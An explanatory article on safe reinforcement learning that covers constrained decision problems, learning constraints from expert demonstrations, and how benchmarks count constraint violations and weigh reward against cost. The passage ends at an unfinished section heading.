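# Evaluation metrics for learned constraints and cost functions in safe reinforcement learning

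## Constraints, cost functions and how they are learned

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to do a task while keeping some measured cost, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door without running into people. Programmers can sometimes write the limit down, but researchers often have to estimate it from data, usually recordings of an expert who already behaves safely. They then need to check both how the trained agent behaves and whether the estimated limit is right.

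### The constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state $s$ (where the robot is, how fast the nearby cars are going) and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from its observations. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$. The total reward over an episode is the return, or task reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return. Most formulations also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

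Nothing in this set-up rules out an unpleasant way of earning reward. A designer could subtract a penalty for every collision, but would then have to guess how much reward a collision is worth. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, whose standard treatment is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which assigns each state and action a non-negative safety cost, and a cost budget $d$. The problem is then

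$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces. Suppose three policies earn average returns of 90, 70 and 50 at average costs of 40, 20 and 5. With a budget of 25, the second one is the answer. The third is safer, but the problem gives no credit for budget left unspent.

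Many algorithms solve this constrained problem by training on $r-\lambda c$ and adjusting the weight $\lambda$ during training. They raise $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds the budget and lower it when the average cost is below the budget. This again penalizes cost in the reward, but the algorithm finds the size of the penalty and the designer only has to set the budget.

For example, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, assigns a cost of 1 to every step on which a robot exceeds a speed limit, leaves its permitted region or touches the ground with a restricted limb. Another of its costs grows with the robot's height above a threshold. The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its undiscounted total cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25.

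### Hard constraints, soft constraints and chance constraints

A constraint on average cost allows individual episodes to exceed the limit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) illustrates this with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". The rule applies to every episode if it is a hard constraint, but only to the average across episodes if it is a soft one. An agent that uses 2 units in each of nine episodes and 12 in the tenth averages 3 units per episode, so it satisfies the soft constraint but violates the hard one.

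In a constrained Markov decision process, the budget determines whether a constraint is hard or soft. Costs are never negative, so the average cost can be zero only if no episode incurs a cost. A budget of zero therefore gives a hard constraint, and any positive budget gives a soft one. (For the energy rule, the cost would be the energy used beyond 3 units.) Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work with hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often hard. Gaurav and colleagues object that in an environment with any randomness, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. In practice, even Anwar and colleagues train with a very small positive budget, because their learned cost function is never exactly zero and a budget of zero would exclude every policy.

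*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to state a safety requirement. Knowing four of them is enough to follow most of the literature.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]\le d$ | The average episode stays within budget |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\le d]=1$ | Every episode stays within budget |
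| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{any } s_t \text{ unsafe}]\le \delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of episodes ever enter an unsafe state |
| Per-step constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c_t\le d]=1$ for every $t$ | No single step costs more than the limit |

Some of these constraints imply others. If each unsafe step costs 1 and nothing is discounted, the probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that expected number to 0.1 also limits the probability to 0.1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to design a cost function. For an episode of $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. The total cost of an episode is then the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, and keeping its average at or below zero enforces the chance constraint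 that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most $\delta$.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode implies the same limit on the probability of any unsafe step, but the reverse does not hold. A policy that becomes unsafe in 5% of episodes and stays unsafe for 40 steps each time meets a chance constraint of 0.1, yet it averages two unsafe steps per episode, twenty times an expected-cost budget of 0.1. According to Tomilin and colleagues, expected cumulative cost is still the most widely used formulation. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints provide a higher level of safety but usually lower reward. There are also several ways to count violations once a policy is running.

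### Why researchers learn constraints from data

All of this assumes that someone has written $c$ down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who keep to an implicit speed limit and minimum gap that depend on traffic, road rules, weather and social norms. Few drivers could state the function they are using, but they can demonstrate it by driving.

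Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon. An agent can cross either of two bridges to a goal, and it earns more reward the faster it gets there. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator in which the agent trains doesn't include the lion, so an agent that simply maximises reward learns to take the lower bridge and is eaten once deployed. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route over the upper bridge. This route earns less reward in the simulator, which is a useful clue because a competent expert who gives up reward probably has a reason.

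One could record that reason as a lower reward for the lower bridge instead. This is the approach of inverse reinforcement learning, the older field that infers a reward function from behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain with a small example why a constraint can carry over better. The shortest path earns 10 and the second shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path explains that, since 8.5 is less than 9. Now move to a world where the second path earns only 8. The penalised path still nets 8.5, and the agent goes straight through the place the expert avoided. A constraint that forbids the place would have held. (The flip side is that the constraint holds even where the expert was only expressing a mild preference.)

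### The inference loop

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraint that expert demonstrations obey, usually assuming that the task reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether somebody is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Fixing the reward removes this ambiguity by assumption. The defence is that the task itself ("get there quickly") is often easy to write down, and the unwritten part is what to avoid on the way.

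With the reward in hand, the method is a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint, which at the start forbids nothing.
2. Run the policy and compare its trajectories with the expert's.
3. Mark as forbidden the rewarding behaviour that the policy shows and the expert avoided.
4. Train again, and repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

One round may be enough in the two-bridge world. The first policy crosses the lower bridge, which the expert never did, so the learner forbids that bridge and the next policy crosses the upper one. Larger worlds take more rounds. In a grid-world example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the agent first heads straight for the goal. After the learner forbids that route, the agent finds the next-best shortcut, which the expert also avoided, and the learner forbids that too.

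Step 3 needs a rule for what to forbid, because the expert has failed to do a great many things, most of them harmless. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one that much later work has built on. It picks the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, under a "maximum-entropy" model of an expert who favours high-reward trajectories without always choosing the best. For a candidate constraint $C$ and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$,

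$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z_C^{\,N}}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i),\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau}e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau).$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, and $\beta\ge 0$ describes how closely the expert pursues reward. The expert acts at random when $\beta=0$ and approaches a perfect optimiser as $\beta$ grows. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything $C$ forbids and 0 otherwise. The normaliser $Z_C$ is the sum of the weights of all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

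The demonstrations and the reward are fixed, so only $C$ can vary. If $C$ forbids any demonstrated trajectory, the product is zero. The other candidates all have the same numerator, so the best constraint has the smallest $Z_C$, meaning it rules out the highest-reward trajectories that the expert did not take.

In a numerical example with $\beta=1$, the lower bridge has a total reward of 2, the upper bridge has 1, and a long, harmless detour has −1. The expert makes five recorded trips, all over the upper bridge.

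| What $C$ forbids | Probability of the upper bridge on one trip | Likelihood of the five trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| The detour | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| The lower bridge | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The lower bridge and the detour | 1 | 1 |
| The upper bridge | 0 | 0 |

Forbidding the lower bridge raises the log-likelihood by 6.1. Forbidding the detour as well raises it by a further 0.6, so the constraint that forbids both scores highest, even though the detour is safe. Maximizing likelihood alone tends to favour over-restrictive constraints, so ICRL methods usually add a penalty for restrictions. Here, a penalty of 1 per forbidden route would make the learner forbid only the lower bridge. But the correct penalty is not known in advance, and a penalty of 0.5 would lead the learner to forbid the detour too.

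The formula also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes; later methods use a modified version for random environments. It assumes that the expert never breaks the constraint, so if a sixth trip had crossed the lower bridge, forbidding that bridge would score zero, whether or not there was a lion. Softer, neural-network versions also suffer from bad demonstrations. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues raised the share of expert trajectories containing violations from 20% to 50% and then 80%, and the trained policies broke the true constraint more often as the share rose.

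Scobee and Sastry search through a finite list of states, actions and features, adding one item at a time. This doesn't work for a robot whose joints move continuously, so Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, where 1 means permitted. Each update raises the output for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current policy did, so the two changes counteract each other where the behaviours overlap.

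Gaurav and colleagues adapt the loop to soft constraints by dropping the likelihood and instead looking for a cost function that gives the policies learned so far the highest possible cost while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget.

### Other evidence than demonstrations alone

Control engineering has a family of methods related to ICRL, called constrained inverse optimal control. These methods use the mathematical conditions that any optimal trajectory under a constraint must satisfy. Roughly, if the expert passed up a small change of course that would have earned more reward, some constraint must have prevented it at that point. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares the two families. The control methods need few demonstrations, but they typically require known equations of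 motion and a constraint whose general shape is known. ICRL requires neither, but it relies on trial and error, during which the agent may violate the constraint it is meant to learn. The paper's method learns a model of the motion from the demonstrations, then simulates more rewarding alternatives near the expert's path and treats them as examples of forbidden behavior.

Demonstrations are harder to collect than comparisons. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the cost function from people who judge which of two trajectories is safer and label each as safe or unsafe. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for comparisons, sets the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ at $\sigma(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))$, where $\hat C$ is the learned total cost and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which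 maps any number to a probability.

Most of these methods need someone to separate the task from the safety rule beforehand, either by supplying the reward or by collecting separate labels for each. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) drops that requirement and learns from preferences that mix several unknown objectives. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption that all the experts want the same thing. It sorts their trajectories into groups, then learns a separate reward for each group and one constraint shared by all of them.

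### Two objects, two scores

A learned constraint is a function that marks behaviour as costly or forbidden, and a policy is a rule for acting. Because a separate training run uses the constraint to produce the policy, a good score for one does not guarantee a good score for the other.

A policy can match the expert even when the learned constraint is wrong, because several constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In the bridge example, an agent that may use only the upper bridge behaves exactly like the expert, whether or not the learner has wrongly closed the detour. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) reports that a simulated ant robot's policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe, although the method had not exactly recovered the true constraint, which the experimenters had built into the environment. Gaurav and colleagues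 prove that an idealised version of their loop ends with the expert's behaviour, but they do not guarantee that it recovers the true constraint.

A learned constraint can also be more accurate without producing visibly better behaviour. In one of Gaurav and colleagues' grid-worlds, the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' ICRL method had a mean squared error of 0.11 against the true constraint, compared with 0.31 for a competing method adapted from imitation learning. Yet the two policies were about equally unlike the expert, at 1.73 and 1.76 on a scale where zero is a perfect match.

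Li and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the learned cost function does well when tested on its own but still misleads the policy. A model trained on comparisons learns to rank trajectories by cost, but a budget applies to their average cost. Suppose four trajectories have true costs of 5, 10, 20 and 165, and the budget is 25. A model that assigns them costs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 ranks every pair and labels every trajectory as safe or unsafe correctly. However, its average is 18.75, which is within budget, while the true average is 50.

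## Ways of counting constraint violations

Most results tables in safe reinforcement learning have a column for violations, but authors count them differently. Some count unsafe steps, others count episodes that contain an unsafe step, and others count episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget. The choice can change which of two policies appears safer.

Two policies each run for ten episodes of 1,000 steps, in which every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25 per episode. Policy A is unsafe for 250 steps in one episode and for none in the other nine. Policy B is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode.

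In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of episodes, $T_i$ is the length of episode $i$, $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of that episode, $C_i=\sum_t c_{i,t}$ is its total cost, and $d$ is the budget. The costs have to come from the true constraint, even if the policy was trained on a learned one. Otherwise, a learned constraint that forbade nothing would result in zero violations for every policy.

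| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 25 | 25 |
| Violations per time step | $\sum_{i,t}\mathbb{1}[c_{i,t}>0]\,/\,\sum_i T_i$ | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with any violation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbb{1}[\max_t c_{i,t}>0]$ | 10% | 100% |
| Episodes over budget | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbb{1}[C_i>d]$ | 10% | 0% |
| Mean excess, all episodes | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max(0,C_i-d)$ | 22.5 | 0 |
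| Mean excess, over-budget episodes only | the same sum, divided by the number of episodes over budget | 225 | none over budget |
| Worst episode | $\max_i C_i$ | 250 | 25 |
| Tail cost, worst 20% | mean of the largest 20% of the $C_i$ | 125 | 25 |

Which policy is safer depends on what the cost represents. If an unsafe step means touching a person, A is clearly better because B touches somebody in every episode. If it means running a motor too hot, 25 such steps may do no harm while 250 burn the motor out.

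### What each measure tests

Mean episodic cost measures whether a policy meets the expected-cost requirement of the constrained Markov decision process, and both policies meet it exactly. However, the formal requirement usually discounts later costs, while results tables usually report undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start, so a policy can meet a discounted budget and still collide often late in the episode.

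The mean cost also depends on how large a cost the designer assigned to each violation. The benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues has flat costs of 1 per violating step, as well as a cost that grows with how deep a robot's foot lands inside a hazard. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of 10 for hitting an obstacle in its particle simulations. A mean cost of 25 corresponds to 25 violating steps if each costs 1, but 2.5 if each costs 10, so mean costs from different benchmarks are not comparable.

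Violations per time step measure the share of time steps on which a policy violates a constraint. A per-step constraint with a limit of zero requires this share to be zero. A positive share is easy to understand, but it doesn't correspond to any of the four requirements in the previous section.

The per-step violation rate is ambiguous when episodes differ in length. Suppose a walking robot violates a constraint in 5 of its first 10 steps, then falls, which ends the episode. It then completes a second episode of 990 steps without a violation. Pooling all the steps gives a violation rate of 0.5%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%. Falling early also limits an episode's total cost, so a policy that falls often can look safe on mean episodic cost just because its episodes are short.

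The share of episodes with at least one violation estimates the probability that a chance constraint limits. If the constraint allows 10% of episodes to become unsafe, A just passes and B fails badly. This share depends on episode length. If a policy has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, about 10% of its 100-step episodes and 63% of its 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation.

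It also needs many episodes. If A's true violation rate is one episode in ten, a test of ten new episodes has a 35% chance of containing no violations, and A would then have a perfect score on every row of the table. Even a hundred test episodes without a violation only rule out a true rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The share of episodes over budget tests the almost-sure requirement, so strictly any share above zero is a failure. In practice, authors report the size of the share rather than a pass or fail. The share can be large even when the mean cost is comfortably under budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports final results for a simulated swimming robot in which one method averaged a cost of 21.3 against a budget of 25 but exceeded that budget in 38% of episodes.

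A small change in the budget can change this measure greatly. If the budget drops from 25 to 24, policy B goes from 0% of episodes over budget to 100%, with no change in its behaviour. The mean excess rises only from 0 to 1, so the two are best reported together. The excess measures how severe the breaches are, and none of the four requirements limits it directly.

Tail cost is the average over the worst episodes, and researchers call it conditional value at risk, a term from finance. For a tail share $\alpha$, sort the episodes from most to least costly and average the first $\alpha N$ of them:

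$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} C_{(i)},\qquad C_{(1)}\ge C_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge C_{(N)}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the tail cost is the mean episodic cost, and at $\alpha=1/N$ it is the cost of the worst episode. Some authors index the measure by the share of episodes they leave out, so that 0.9 means the worst 10%. For policy A the tail cost falls from 250 to 125 to 50 as the tail widens from 10% to 20% to 50% of episodes, while for policy B it stays at 25. A limit on tail cost is stricter than the same limit on the mean and more lenient than the same limit on every episode. The worst episode is the natural check on an almost-sure requirement, but its cost can rise and never fall as episodes are added, so worst-episode costs aren't comparable between papers that ran different numbers of episodes.

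The worst case can also be a single moment within an episode. Wang and colleagues' constraint is a function $h(s)$ that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones (they write it as $c$, which here already stands for cost). Their training objective looks for the policy that minimizes

$$\max\Big\{\max_t h(s_t),\ L-z\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the total task cost, such as distance from the target, and $z$ is a ceiling on it. The whole expression is at or below zero only if every moment was safe and the task cost stayed under the ceiling. A thousand very safe steps can't make up for one unsafe one, as they could in an average. The method then searches for the lowest ceiling that some policy can meet.

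### One name, several units

Wang and colleagues report a "violation rate", the share of 100 test episodes in which the robots incur any constraint penalty. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, report a "violation frequency", the share of training epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the budget. An epoch in their experiments is 20,000 steps between policy updates, or twenty episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps.

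If each policy's ten episodes are treated as one training epoch, Policy B has a violation rate of 100% by Wang and colleagues' definition and 0% by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and a violation frequency of 0%. Policy A scores 10%, 10% and 0% on the same three measures. Violation frequency does not capture A's single disastrous episode because the epoch's average is exactly 25.

Papers also differ in what they count as a violation. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a running robot commits a violation when it comes within 9 units of a wall, whether or not it touches the wall. This is a sensible safety margin, but a reader who sees "violation rate" will probably assume it counts crashes.

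A formula in an appendix doesn't always establish which average a paper reports. Zhang and colleagues define violation magnitude as the average excess over the episodes that went over budget. For one method on a task where a racing car presses buttons, they report that 87.3% of training episodes went over the budget of 25, with a magnitude of 33.1 and an average cost of 57.3. By their definition, the excess averaged over all episodes would be 0.873 × 33.1, or 28.9. The average cost could then be at most 25 + 28.9 = 53.9, because episodes under budget can only lower it. The reported 57.3 is higher, and differences between the five training runs are too small to explain this. The figures are consistent if 33.1 is the average over all episodes, in which case over-budget episodes exceeded the limit by about 38 on average. Comparisons between methods within the paper may well still hold, but anyone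 comparing its magnitudes with another paper's should know which average each uses.

### Violations during training

All the measures so far can be applied to a finished policy. But a policy that ends up safe may have been unsafe for most of its training, and the common algorithms inherently tend to exceed the cost budget while learning.

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight $\lambda$ on cost during training, which can make the cost oscillate around its budget. The basic version adds a fixed fraction of the current excess over the budget to $\lambda$ after each update. If that fraction is 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the average costs at four successive updates are 45, 45, 35 and 25 against a budget of 25, then $\lambda$ goes to 2, 4, 5 and 5. It peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, and it falls only after the cost has dropped below the budget. By then the policy is overcautious,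 so $\lambda$ falls, the cost climbs past the budget again and the cycle repeats.

Tomilin and colleagues measure the total damage with cumulative violation. If $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's mean episodic cost after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

Cumulative violation is the average excess over the budget during training, as a fraction of the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a run's cost is 75 for the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 50 for a quarter of the time, so the score is 12.5/25 = 0.5. Costs below the budget don't offset costs above it. A run whose cost is 37.5 throughout training also scores 0.5, although it never becomes safe, so cumulative violation can't replace a test of the final policy.

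They computed it for four algorithms on the easiest level of their eight tasks, with ten training runs each. They also reported reward efficiency, the average return over all of training divided by the best final return any of the constrained methods reached on the task. It is high for a method that reaches high returns early in training.

P3O subtracts a penalty for going over budget and raises the penalty when violations occur. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks and had the highest average efficiency, 0.59 against 0.51 and 0.48. But it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one, counting two tasks where all methods tied at zero because none ever went over budget. On a task where a humanoid robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself.

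The two Lagrangian methods suggest that fast learning doesn't always require more violations. One uses the basic update. The other, PPOPID, also reacts to the size of the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing, so it responds sooner. PPOPID violated less on every task where either method violated at all, and its average efficiency was only slightly lower. Some of the overshoot seems to come from slow correction, which a better update can reduce.

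A method can avoid violations because it has not learned the task. On the humanoid speed task, all four methods were within budget by the end of training, but only FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS barely learned the task, and its robot hardly ran, so it was unlikely to exceed the speed limit.

Cumulative violation doesn't distinguish one long breach from many short ones. Belouadah and colleagues separate the two with a pair of metrics. With $\bar C_k$ for the average episodic cost in epoch $k$, violation frequency over a window of $K$ epochs is

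$$\mathrm{VF}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}[\bar C_k>d].$$

Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a breach to the return within budget, averaged over breaches. If the average cost is over budget in epochs 40 to 43 and back within it in epoch 44, the time to safety is 4. (A third metric, reward preservation, divides the return after the recovery by the return before it.)

The paper's own algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrangian update as soon as the cost exceeds the budget. The correction is smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overcorrecting. Of the six methods whose recovery the paper tabulates, CSPO recovered fastest on six of nine tasks. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian method, was faster on the other three. On one of these, a running half-cheetah, APPO recovered in 3.2 epochs and CSPO in 8.2.

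The table gives counts of violations instead of frequencies, and its results show why a count alone isn't enough. On the simulated four-legged "ant", CSPO and the basic Lagrangian method had almost the same number of violations, 123 and 122, but CSPO took an average of 5 epochs to get back within budget, while the Lagrangian method took 14. On the humanoid, CUP had 36 violations and CSPO had 101, but CUP recovered more slowly, in 6.3 epochs compared with 4.9. Someone who looked only at time to safety would prefer CSPO on the humanoid, which might be a mistake because it had far more violations.

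Another weakness of time to safety is that it averages over breaches, so a method can improve its score by adding short breaches to its long ones. A run that is still over budget when training stops also has no recovery time for its last breach, which may be its worst, so authors need to say how they count that breach.

### When training violations matter

On a physical robot, a violation during training is a real fall or collision, so a slow recovery can do more damage. At twenty steps a second, the 14 epochs that the Lagrangian method needed to recover on the ant task would mean nearly four hours above the constraint limit per breach, compared with about an hour and a half for CSPO.

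Belouadah and colleagues' violation frequency includes only violations after the first 30% of training steps. This is reasonable for studying whether an algorithm settles down, but it omits the start of training, which matters most on hardware because the policy is least trained then. Cumulative violation covers the whole run, so it is better suited to tracking the risk of damage to robots.

This metric registers only cost above the budget, so it still isn't a count of accidents. Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, a method could be unsafe for 25 steps in every one of its 500,000 episodes, a total of 12.5 million unsafe steps, and still score zero. For a robot that can break, the total number of unsafe events since the first training step is less misleading, preferably with a description of the worst ones.

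Some of those events may be unavoidable. Tomilin and colleagues found that every method noticeably exceeded the budget on two of their navigation tasks, and they explain that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. A constraint learned beforehand from demonstrations could help, because the agent could consult it before its first accident. However, learning the constraint with the ICRL loop also takes trial and error, so that step should be done in simulation.

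A crash in simulation does no damage and only requires a reset, so if a policy is trained there and deployed once finished, only the finished policy's violations matter. The training figures from these benchmarks also don't reliably predict what would happen on hardware. One step of Tomilin and colleagues' humanoid lasts 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps would take 87 days of continuous running, and nobody is likely to train a real humanoid from scratch for that long. A more plausible plan is to train in simulation and then continue on the robot, in which case the count should restart when training moves to the robot.

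The training record is useful even when all the training is simulated, because if the cost keeps swinging above and below the budget, whether the last policy is safe depends partly on when the experimenter stopped training. Belouadah and colleagues guard against this by averaging their main results over the last 100 epochs. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but a robot runs only one of those policies, and many of them can exceed the budget even when the average is within it. Whoever deploys a policy has to test it again on new episodes.

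## Weighing task reward against violations

A violation count means little without the reward, and vice versa, because a robot can avoid hitting anyone by standing still, and a policy trained without regard for cost usually earns the most reward.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) report both extremes on a single task. An agent has to cross two rooms to reach a goal, gaining 1 point on arrival and losing 0.01 per step. Each step inside a marked area incurs a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 5 per episode. Episodes stop after 1,000 steps, so an agent that never arrives scores −10. The table shows three of the thirteen methods they trained. A "safe goal" is an episode in which the agent reached the goal within budget.

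| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Goals during training | Safe goals during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-PID | −10.0 | 0.0 | 15 | 0 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.7 | 36.7 | 10,034 | 3.5 |
| SafeDSR | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3,491 | 2,138 |

TRPO-PID ended up perfectly safe but never reached the goal. PPO-Lag reached it about 10,000 times but exceeded the safety budget in nearly every episode. SafeDSR, the paper's proposed method, reached the goal and stayed within budget, but it was tuned for this work, while most of its competitors ran at default settings.

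### Best reward within the budget

The usual way to combine task reward and violations is to discard every policy that exceeds the budget and rank the rest by reward. This follows directly from the constrained decision problem.

Tomilin and colleagues rank eight methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The winner at each level of a task is the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25.

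| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Growing penalty for exceeding the budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limited policy updates | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | Basic Lagrangian update | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | Faster-reacting Lagrangian update | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 1 | 50% |
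| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |

No method dominated in the comparison. P3O won most often but exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of the settings. PPOLag almost always stayed within budget but usually earned less reward.

Some of these wins mean very little. PPO ignores cost, yet it won twice because the way it learned to move happened to incur costs of only 20 and 22 on those tasks. A budget that a method can meet while ignoring cost doesn't test how well methods handle constraints. P3O won the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with four of its feet off the ground, but no method solved that version. P3O earned a reward of 0.1 and the other methods within budget earned 0.0, whereas P3O earned 16.6 on the easiest version.

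The sharp cutoff also affects which method wins, because most of the methods target a cost of 25 and many finish within a point of it. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPOLag, which earned 34.3 at 24.9. With a cutoff of 26, three of the 24 wins would go to a different method. CRPO would go from three wins to five, and FOCOPS from six to five.

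The share of settings within budget has the same weakness. PPOPID exceeded the budget on four of the eight tasks at the middle level, by at most 1.5 each time. Each of these counts as much as PPO's cost of 1,245 on the running humanoid.

### Pareto comparison and weighted scores

Policies can be compared by Pareto efficiency without setting a cost budget. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy in the comparison has both a higher return and a lower cost. The three policies that illustrated the constrained decision problem are all efficient: a fast one (return 90, cost 40), a moderate one (70, 20) and a cautious one (50, 5). A policy with a return of 60 and a cost of 30 would not be efficient, because the moderate policy has a higher return and a lower cost.

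This often leaves several policies standing. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning problems such as power-plant scheduling and fuel blending, choose among them with a weighted score:

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Here $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are the reward and cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each environment, and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. They compute the score for 101 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, and the method that wins at the most values counts as the best performer.

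The table shows the results of this for the three policies above, before and after adding a useless policy with a return of 50 and a cost of 400.

| Policy | Weights won, three policies | Weights won, useless policy added |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (90, 40) | 47 | 91 |
| Moderate (70, 20) | 7 | 2 |
| Cautious (50, 5) | 47 | 8 |

The moderate policy, which was the right choice under a budget of 25, scores highest at only 7 of the 101 weights. If its return were 67 instead of 70, it would score highest at none. A weighted sum tends to select extreme policies and can miss a compromise that a budget would select.

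The useless policy never wins, but its huge cost stretches the cost scale so much that the difference between 5 and 40 looks trivial. The fast policy then wins almost everywhere. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour high-reward methods. Dividing each cost by the budget would at least stop a bad policy from changing the scale.

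Pareto efficiency is also relative to the other methods tested. TRPOLag, a Lagrangian method with limited policy updates, was efficient in seven of the eight environments and the best performer in three. But it stayed within the budget of 25 in only five, so it was both efficient and over budget in at least two.

For these planning problems, optimisation software can compute the best possible reward under the constraints. Ramanujam and colleagues could therefore check whether any method came within 35% of that reward at a cost below 25. In three environments none did, although the weighted scores still ranked one method best in each. Few robot benchmarks have a known optimum, and without one it is hard to tell whether the top-ranked method is good or just the least bad of a weak group.

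### Feasible reward and safe goals

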